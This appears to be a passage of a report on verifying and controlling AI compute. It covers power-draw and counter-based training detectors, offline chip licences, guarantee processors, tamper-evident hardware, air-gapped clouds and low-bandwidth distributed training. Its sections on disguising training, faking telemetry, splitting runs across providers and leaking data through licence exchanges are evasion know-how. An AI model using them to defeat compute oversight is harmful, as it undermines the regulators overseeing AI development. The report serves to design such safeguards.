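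$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j - \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames and $k_j$ is the frequency band that the path passes through in frame $j$. The term $L_j$ measures how much the oscillation in that band stands out from those in other bands, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each band that the path moves up or down. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score. Random fluctuations get a low score because their strongest frequency jumps from one frame to the next.

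The detector found at least 96% of the undisguised training runs when its threshold was set so that 1% of training-free windows caused a false alarm. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of the runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% of those whose rhythm varied moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average the power over no more than half a second. If each reading covers a full second, the high and low phases of the cycle largely cancel out, and detection falls to about a third. The meter should also sit between the accelerators and any equipment that smooths the building's power draw for the grid.

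The study's only hardware measurements were made on single A100 GPUs. They covered the overhead of disguising training and an oscillation caused by the card's own power controller. A single card can't reproduce the main signal, because the large swings in power come from many GPUs waiting for one another. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the draw could change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused together, so a real building's meter could plausibly pick up the rhythm. But the detection rates are predictions that still need to be tested on a real cluster.

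| | Built-in counters | Probe on the power cables | Building's power meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 2 or more |
| Evidence | 1,404 real runs on up to eight GPUs | 930 real recordings of one GPU, plus 680 of disguised training | Simulated power traces |
| Time needed for one result | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
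| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training found, with 1% false alarms |
| Who controls the instrument | The operator, unless the chip prevents it | The auditor | The auditor |

### How many alarms would be right

An accuracy of 98.2% doesn't mean that 98.2% of alarms would be right. That share depends on how much of the monitored hardware is training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training. In a single 30-second window, the classifier catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. The share of alarms that are right is then only

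$$\frac{99}{99 + 303} \approx 25\%.$$

The more common training is, the more reliable the alarms become:

| GPUs training, out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

The experiment was closest to the bottom row because 62% of its runs were training. A provider whose customers mostly run inference would be closer to the top row.

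Repeated readings can help a great deal, but only with the right rule. If a single flagged window were enough to raise an alarm and the errors were random, almost 98% of the innocent GPUs would raise one within an hour. If the provider instead waited for three flagged windows in a row, it would still catch about 97 of the 100 GPUs that were training, and the expected number of false alarms among the other 9,900 would be

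$$9{,}900 \times 0.0306^3 \approx 0.3.$$

As with location checks, this works only if the errors are random. If 3% of innocent customers run programs that always resemble training, the classifier will flag the same 303 GPUs all day, and waiting won't help. The published error rates are per window, so they don't show how often the same job is misclassified repeatedly.

Kimpson and colleagues found that classifiers using power readings from a building's meter could persistently mistake other work for training. They simulated five loads that had a regular rhythm but didn't train a model, including a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. The classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training. A provider could investigate such a job once, record the explanation and ignore further alarms about it, but would have to look again if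 the customer changed what it was running.

For repeated readings from a building, Kimpson and colleagues used a running total in place of a fixed number of alarms. For each five-minute window they calculated $p$, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows with a score at least as high. They then multiplied the total by

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and raised an alarm when it exceeded 1,000. A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough. A typical window, with $p = 0.5$, multiplies it by about 0.7, so a few unusual readings in an otherwise ordinary day have little effect. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run caused an alarm. Like the three-in-a-row rule, the method depends on errors in different windows being independent.

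A provider would also do better to judge whole jobs than single GPUs. The scheduler already records which GPUs belong to the same job. If the classifier flags 990 of a job's 1,000 GPUs, the provider has much better evidence of training than if it had checked only one, although the classifier may make the same mistake on GPUs that run the same program.

The user can set the confidence threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm. A higher threshold misses more training but causes fewer false alarms. If it caught only 90 of the 100 GPUs but cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% (assumed figures), there would be about 10 false alarms, and 90% of all alarms would be correct. The best threshold depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. A provider that only emails the customer to ask about the job can tolerate hundreds of false alarms a day, but one that cuts the customer off can tolerate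 hardly any.

### Disguised jobs and false readings

An operator can partly disguise training, but doing so either slows it down or requires more computation. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the slowdown was 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every disguise once it had learned from examples of it. When they withheld one kind of disguise at a time from its training, it caught an average of 92.2% of the withheld kind, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest kinds. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy across all jobs.) The researchers had designed the hardest kinds with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, so a regulator would have good reason to keep the details of its own classifier secret. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs at once, which is encouraging because large runs need many GPUs.

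The probe had a similar weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises it hadn't seen before, but only 48% to 88% under a fourth, depending on the language model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule for that disguise, so it might work less well against a new one. In the simulations of a whole building, the most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but only 13% of the runs were still undetected after a full day.

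Improving the classifier doesn't help if the readings are false. Software on the node reads the counters and reports the values. A cloud provider can usually trust its readings from a virtual server, but a bare-metal tenant, or a developer with its own data centre, could send readings recorded during an innocent job.

Rahman and Tajdari describe three protections that counters would need before a regulator could rely on them:

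- The values have to come from a part of the chip or its firmware that the owner can't alter.
- A signature and a fresh number have to protect the readings on their way to the regulator, so that nobody can change or replay them.
- Attestation has to show that the genuine monitoring program is running.

These protections require tamper-resistant hardware features. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which attests firmware but not the readings, doesn't yet provide all of them.

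An independent power meter can partly check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's during 49 jobs. For ordinary jobs, each additional watt in the GPU's own reading corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the plug. During some disguised jobs, the plug's readings also reflected extra activity elsewhere in the computer that the GPU's counters did not record. An owner who sent false readings would therefore have to make them agree with a meter that someone else controlled.

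An auditor who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the operator's software, but needs much more access. Someone has to open the server, fit the probe and seal it against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably also have to monitor the site continuously. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 probes. Fitting them to a random sample would be cheaper, but the operator would know which GPUs had one and could use the others for anything it wanted to hide. Shavit's random inspections avoid this problem because every monitored chip keeps a log before anyone knows which chips the inspectors will choose.

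The amount of data would also be a burden. At two bytes per reading, 10 million readings a second produce about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day. The slower rate that gave 95% accuracy would produce less than 7 gigabytes. A small computer beside the probe could also process the readings and send only the result.

Processing the readings on site would also help protect the operator's secrets. In earlier studies, attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. A developer might therefore object more strongly to a fast probe than to counters read once a second. Of the three, a developer would probably accept a slow meter on the building's power supply most readily, but it can't show which GPUs are training or whose job they are running.

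### One run split across several providers

Rahman and Tajdari cite a working paper, *Detecting Compute Structuring*, in which Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that regulators could detect a training run that a customer has split across several cloud providers to avoid reporting it. Rahman and Tajdari say the argument depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own GPUs.

Suppose a rule requires providers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a customer splits a run of exactly that size equally among five providers. Each handles about 14 million chip-hours and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so none has to report. If the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, all five would report, and a regulator could add up the totals. The customer would then need at least ten providers to avoid every report, each supplying well over a million chip-hours, and would have to keep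 all the parts of the run working together.

The regulator can't identify a split training run just by adding up every chip-hour that a customer buys. Many companies spread their inference over several clouds so that an outage at one doesn't stop their service, and their totals could look the same as those of a split run. But if the providers report only training, and one of the five mistakes its share of the run for inference, the regulator's total falls to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below the original threshold.

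The regulator also needs to know how much computing each part used. The scheduler's records show this if the provider is honest. Power readings are a poor substitute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation a machine could have done.

A regulator can add up five reports only if it knows that the customers have the same owner, so it would first need ownership checks like those in the November rule. Even if every classifier worked perfectly, the regulator would still lack data from providers in countries that don't share their records.

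Shavit considered a similar problem, in which several chip owners each contribute a small part of their hardware to a shared run, so inspecting one owner might reveal nothing. Shavit proposed treating all the chips in the world as a single pool and sampling from it. With 10 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would require about five times as many. Countries would also have to let international inspectors examine their chips, which they might refuse.

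### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning involves both inference, to generate attempts at a task, and training, to learn from them. None of the three studies tested it. This is a serious gap because OpenAI and Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, so an inspector might well need to confirm that it had stopped.

A classifier that judges 30-second windows would probably label a GPU as doing inference while it generated attempts and as training while it updated the weights. Both labels would be correct, but a rule that required several training windows in a row before raising an alarm might never raise one. Some developers also generate attempts on one group of GPUs and update the weights on another, so the first group does only inference even though all its work is for training. At a building's meter, long and irregular attempts might also obscure the steady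 rhythm that the detector relies on.

This could lead a regulator to underestimate the size of a run. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 80% of it to generate attempts. A regulator that counted only the windows labelled as training would get 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The share used for generation varies between runs, so the regulator couldn't correct the total with a standard multiplier.

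Network traffic might be better evidence than power draw. After each training update, the new weights have to reach the GPUs that generate the next attempts, whereas a finished model serving customers can keep the same weights for weeks. A provider could look for large, regular transfers from GPUs that appear to be training to GPUs that appear to be doing inference. Nobody has shown how reliable this would be, and some ordinary services also update their models often.

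The developer's own records would be more reliable if inspectors could check them. The training records Shavit proposes would show what share of a run's steps used reinforcement learning, and the weights saved by the chips would make those records hard to fake. Without such records, a rule could count the inference that generates attempts as part of the training run. The provider would then have to distinguish that inference from inference that serves customers, and the GPUs' power and temperature might look the same for both.

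## Building permission into the chip: offline licences and guarantee processors

Power readings and telemetry can show that a chip is training a model, but they can't stop it. So far, stopping a chip has depended on a company that holds the right password, or on an owner who would lose something by refusing. An offline licence would build that control into the chip itself. It is a signed permission for a set amount of use, and when that amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

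Chip makers already sell something similar. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. The proposals for AI would require a licence for everything the chip does, and a regulator might decide who gets one.

### How a licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the exchange:

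1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number that it hasn't used before.
2. The owner sends the number to the authority that grants licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip verifies the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works.
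6. At zero, it stops performing some essential part of its work.

The fresh number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy. The chip doesn't need its own connection to the authority. In an emergency, someone could carry the numbers and licences back and forth on a storage device.

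A chip with a remote kill command runs until it receives an order to stop, so its owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. Smuggled GPUs that needed licences would work only until their allowances ran out, wherever they were.

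Slowing an unlicensed chip may be enough, without stopping it completely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the research organisation RAND has described a scheme that slows an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a training run that normally takes 29 days would take almost eight years. The owner might still be able to save a checkpoint, which a sudden stop could prevent.

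### Where to put the check

The quickest version adds the check to the firmware of existing chips, as Petrie (2024) proposes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than that of the last one it used. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last nearly a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

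The chip has to record used serial numbers in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds of licences. With room for 100, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. If there isn't enough room, the chip can request a licence with a fresh random number instead.

A firmware check also gives attackers a single target. An attacker with the right equipment can sometimes make a chip accept altered firmware by briefly disturbing its voltage just as it checks the signature. Petrie's later design therefore spreads the check over as many as 10,000 "security blocks", small circuits that each verify their own licences. Each block also does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the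 circuits beside them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.5\%$$

of them. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors will be a tight fit once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against attackers who measure a block's power use. Even if each block were five times as large, the total would be only 2.5%.

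Having so many blocks also makes it more likely that one will fail. If one block in a million failed each year (an assumed rate), about 1% of chips would lose at least one. A chip could tolerate a few dead blocks, but then an attacker would have fewer to defeat.

Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block, so that finding a way past one type wouldn't unlock the whole chip. One type uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That leaves 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block allowed one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year.

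### Checking the work as well as the chip

A basic licence lets a chip run whatever the workload. Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure that also holds the chip and its memory. The processor can inspect all data and instructions going in and out and block work that breaks a rule.

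A guarantee processor could also issue signed receipts for the computation behind each result. Suppose three devices contribute 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to training a model. Their guarantee processors could add up the receipts and reveal to an inspector only that the total was below 10<sup>22</sup>. If the receipts accounted for all of a data centre's capacity, the developer could also prove that it had not trained a larger model there.

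An owner could use the same hardware to block certain work for a fixed period, in a way that the owner couldn't undo and outsiders could verify. A developer could prove a two-week pause this way, but only if it could define the paused work precisely enough for a processor to detect it. Some distinctions aren't visible in the computation. A model that searches software for security flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

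Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security but take the longest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers replacing a server's network card, which handles the data passing between nodes. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. According to Ansari, nobody has published figures for how much a guarantee processor would slow the chips.

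The cheapest approach is to reuse the performance counters in existing GPUs. Those in the H100 already count operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips, and a licence could set limits on them. But chip makers designed the counters for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the firmware.

| | Existing counters | Embedded off-switches | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the hardware | None, but new logic has to enforce the limits | Thousands of small circuits in each new chip | A processor and an enclosure for one or more chips |
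| What it can limit | Amount of use | Amount of use | Amount and, in some cases, type of work |
| Main strength | Low cost | No single check to defeat | Rules can change as AI changes |
| Main weakness | Easiest to tamper with | Blocks lie exposed across the chip | One processor and one enclosure to defeat |

Ansari recommends counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. This makes sense because a government can inspect and fine a domestic provider, so the hardware doesn't have to withstand a determined attack.

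### How long a licence should last

At an assumed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, a 30-day allowance gives each chip

$$4 \times 10^{14} \times 30 \times 86{,}400 \approx 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

With 100,000 chips, that is enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An authority that discovered a violation just after issuing monthly licences could therefore be too late to stop the run. A shorter licence leaves less time:

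| Length of licence | FLOP per chip | FLOP on 100,000 chips | Share of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | All of it |

These totals are exact only if the chip counts operations. If it counts clock cycles, an owner with more efficient software can perform more operations under the same licence. An H100 running at its theoretical peak would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 30 days.

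Short licences make honest owners more dependent on the authority. The chip stops when no licence arrives, whether the authority refused one or its servers failed. The longest outage an honest owner can survive is therefore also the longest time a violator can keep running the chip after being refused a licence. Hourly licences would run out during an outage like Google's three-hour one.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A three-day licence would let a violator finish about 10% of the run in the table, which seems an acceptable compromise for training. The operator's power controls would still be the faster way to stop a model that was attacking other computers.

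Restarts cause another problem, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. After a power cut, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence at once. A large training job would then have to wait until all its chips had licences, since they work in step.

Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. Even on an ordinary day, the authority would have to issue 2 billion licences, or about 23,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks.

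Owners might also save up licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. In the firmware design, the authority could prevent this by requiring attestation that a chip had used its old licences before it received more. In the design that uses random numbers, the authority would have to limit how many allowances a chip could add together.

### How far away the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones include cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspections. On-chip metering, embedded off-switches and guarantee processors are one step above speculative because they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start is speculative.

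Prototypes exist for parts of these systems. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. According to Petrie and colleagues, developers have used existing confidential computing to prototype evaluations that keep the model secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the model's developer. Neither prototype shows that a guarantee processor could control a training cluster. Ansari found that nobody had manufactured either main design or tested it against physical attacks.

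| Estimate | Development | Replacing older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues, as Ansari reports | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Both estimates count from when chip makers begin serious work. If they began in January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier AI between late 2030 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for 2025–2030. By their estimate, a processor built into the chip could be ready by then only if development went quickly.

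A firmware licence would be much faster to develop. In 2024 Petrie estimated three months for a first version and six for a more robust one, though he had no access to the chips' internal designs. Chip makers would have to do the work themselves, because the chips accept only firmware that their maker has signed.

Governments can require any of this now because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari warns that they may not have long to do so. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new factories and better methods of spreading training over many sites weaken that advantage by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. If development took the full eight years, it would barely finish in time even in the optimistic scenario.

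### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to alter. A tamper-evident device can be altered, but an inspector can quickly see the tampering. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals and cameras for this. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently broken some Cold War seals, but breaking thousands of them in a guarded data centre without anyone noticing would be difficult.

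Tamper evidence works only if an inspector later checks the chip. It suits a treaty between states that allow inspections but doesn't help with a smuggled chip that no inspector will see again. In that case, the enclosure itself has to respond to an attack by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip. One proposal is to coat the chip with a thin layer of reactive particles that burns it when triggered.

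Such an enclosure needs power even during shipping, or an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. An alternative is to derive a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that drilling through it destroys the key. The enclosure must also let out the heat of a chip that draws hundreds of watts. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four devices on sale, all from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware.

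False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 wrongly destroyed its chip each year (an assumed rate), a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year and be interrupted every three or four days. Engineers also could not repair anything inside a sealed enclosure.

Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. To deter companies and criminal groups, breaking it only has to cost more than following the rules. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips but is unlikely to manage thousands, so it would be enough for an attack to leave evidence. This is a realistic standard for a treaty, but deterring a state that is willing to break the rules openly would require a chip that disables itself.

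### Who should hold the signing key

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes hardware licences for AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. It suggests giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders.

The chip maker would be a convenient choice to issue licences because it already signs the firmware. But Petrie argues that it would have a conflict of interest, since refusing a licence to a customer could bring bad publicity. The maker could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed.

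A single government could act quickly, but it could also shut down other countries' chips during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many importing countries to find that unacceptable. Several governments could share control, and the number of signatures required would determine each one's power. A licence needs signatures to keep a chip *running*, so a government can help to stop chips just by refusing to sign. With five governments, the possible rules work as follows:

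| Signatures required | Who can stop all chips | Who can keep its own chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Only all five together | Each government alone |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three |
| All five | Each government alone | Only all five together |

If a licence needs only one of the five signatures, any government with a key can exempt itself from the rules, and if it needs all five, any of them can block licences for the world's AI chips. Requiring three is the most sensible of these options, and chips could still renew their licences when one or two signing services were down. But it would reassure China only if the United States and its allies held fewer than three of the keys.

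Stolen keys would let a thief issue unlimited licences. In the off-switch design, the matching public key is built into the chip's circuits, so nobody could replace it after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage to one batch. In the firmware design, an update could replace the public key, though the thief could still sign licences for any chip whose owner refused the update.

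Losing the keys could be even worse. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip that depended on them could ever get another licence. The authority would therefore need backups in several places, and each backup would be another target for thieves.

### Foreign control and new security holes

Sharing the keys wouldn't satisfy every country, because a state with no key would still depend on others for permission to use hardware it had paid for. NVIDIA opposes kill switches in its chips and could object on the same grounds to any licence that the whole chip depends on.

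One answer is to use guarantee processors only to verify claims, not to stop the chip. Outsiders could then detect a violation but would need sanctions or diplomacy to end it. Another is to grant permanent basic rights, so that small clusters, or approved models with certain safeguards, would keep working without a licence. This would protect hospitals and universities from a dispute between governments, but the authority couldn't reliably repair a loophole in rights it had promised never to change.

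In the original idea for flexHEG, the chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves without any reporting, and no authority would need to know where they were or who owned them. Petrie and colleagues now think this is infeasible, at least for early versions, because nobody could trust new hardware without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

Whether states would keep such an agreement depends partly on what they could gain by breaking it. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which the agreement holds under three conditions. Other states have to detect a violation soon enough that the violator has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race. The states must believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. And they must not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the present balance of power. These limits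 fit a simple calculation. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, the value of racing is

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01,$$

which is almost exactly the value of keeping the agreement. A government that thought the risk was only 2% would have a reason to leave (the result would be 1.10), so the agreement depends heavily on shared beliefs about the danger.

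The new hardware could also help spies. A guarantee processor can see the model's weights and users' data, so a hidden backdoor in it would be extremely valuable to them. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be public, so that experts can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the most serious threat from states, because one change could affect an entire production run.

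Even the exchange of licences could leak data, so operators of air-gapped data centres would have good reason to worry. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers in each exchange, and a sabotaged chip could disguise secrets as random numbers. Smuggling out a 6-terabyte checkpoint this way would take 600 million exchanges, but a single exchange could carry a password.

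### Chips already sold

Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. A firmware licence could reach chips already in use, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases. The warranty condition would give smugglers no reason to install the update, because they have no warranty. Once the update was installed, attestation could confirm that the chip had the new firmware and could no longer return to an older version.

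Engineers could also fit a guarantee processor to an existing server, as a new network card or in a spare slot. Petrie and Aarne think this would be faster than waiting for new chips, though an attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one. Installing the processor would also require access to the server, which a hostile owner would refuse.

Otherwise, governments would have to wait for the old chips to become less important. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would provide half the total after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But they would still work, and anyone refused a licence would have a strong reason to buy them.

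## Hardware without a cloud provider: local clusters and training over the internet

A company that runs its own accelerators on its own premises has no cloud provider to ask who it is, record what it uses or cut it off. Ansari rates cloud providers' usage records as the most immediately available way to monitor AI hardware, but they cover only the machines that each provider runs. They leave out on-premises hardware and networks in which many owners each contribute a few machines to train one model over the internet.

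### Running a cloud system without a connection

Google and Microsoft sell versions of their cloud software for customers to run themselves. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a version for sites with no outside network connection. Google surveys the site to check its space, power and cooling, then designs the system, and a hardware company delivers the racks. The system has its own control plane, so the customer's staff can start virtual servers and run AI services without contacting Google. Google markets it for classified and top-secret data.

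Staff have to download updates on a computer with internet access, copy them to a portable drive and carry the drive inside. They then check that the copy is intact by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint of the files, with the expected one. In its notes for a May 2024 release, Google Cloud (2024) listed more than a dozen security fixes and told customers to upgrade every node to get them. A site updated by hand will usually go longer without such fixes than a connected one, although an attacker would have to get inside to exploit the flaws.

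Microsoft's Azure Local normally stays connected to the company's cloud. According to Microsoft, a standard installation has to contact that cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual servers keep running, but the customer can't create new ones until the installation reconnects. This is a mild version of an offline licence, and it would hardly affect a training job, which could continue for months on servers the customer had already created.

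A disconnected version moves the whole control plane to the customer's site. It needs at least three extra-large servers for management, and the customer's staff do the monitoring and collect the logs. Microsoft supplies a monthly package of updates that staff can install offline. The customer sends Microsoft only registration data, when it sets up the system and when it renews the licence. Microsoft doesn't explain in its FAQ what happens if the licence lapses.

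Microsoft required customers joining the trial to have a long-term contract and a valid business reason for working offline. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) expected the general release in early 2026. In April of that year, Maurer (2026) described the product as suitable for fully air-gapped sites.

Once such a system is running, the vendor can't see which jobs it runs or how many of its GPUs are busy, and can't end a job, close an account or install a repair. The vendor still knows who bought the system and roughly how large it was on delivery, and Google has also surveyed the site. All the vendor can still do is refuse updates or a new licence, which won't worry an owner willing to run old software.

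An inspector inside the building could still check the chips by attestation, which doesn't need a live connection. No one outside could measure a chip's distance by delay, but an inspector standing next to the rack wouldn't need that measurement.

### Training over slow connections

In an ordinary cluster, the GPUs exchange results after every training step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Between separate sites, the connection may carry only 1 gigabit per second. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange means sending

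$$10^{10} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 20 \text{ GB} = 160 \text{ gigabits},$$

which takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging after every step would make the run 17 times as long. If the sites exchange only once every 500 steps, the extra time is

$$\frac{160}{500 \times 10} = 3.2\%.$$

The difficulty is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a method for bringing them back together. Douillard and colleagues published it in 2023, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains how it works:

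1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data, typically for between 30 and 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites exchange these changes, average them and apply the average to the original weights. Every site then starts the next round from the result.

The last two steps can be written as

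$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\theta_t - \theta_{t,r}\right).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared set of weights at the start of a round, $\theta_{t,r}$ is site $r$'s weights after training alone, $R$ is the number of sites, and $\alpha$ is the share of the average change added to the shared weights. When $\alpha = 1$, the new model is the average of the sites' models.

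Real runs have lost more time than the 3.2% in the example. In 2024, Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 nodes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these nodes alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of exchanging results, so they were computing only 82% of the time. The exchange would take far longer over a home connection. Epoch AI puts typical upload speeds at 60 megabits per second, at which sending the 20 GB in the example would take 44 minutes.

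Developers therefore compress what they send. The nodes training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The nodes stored what they left out and added it to the next round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, with pauses of only 70 seconds.

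Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, which doesn't fit the 70-second pause. By the figures above, each participant had about 2 GB to send, which would take 143 seconds at that speed. The connections were probably a good deal faster.

The model also learns less from the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces what the model learns as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single-site run to match it, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

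Large companies can use the same methods between their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that two data centres training a 5-billion-weight model with one-second steps would need a connection of 183 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy 90% of the time with ordinary training, and 3 gigabits per second with the new method.

### INTELLECT-2: volunteers generate, one cluster learns

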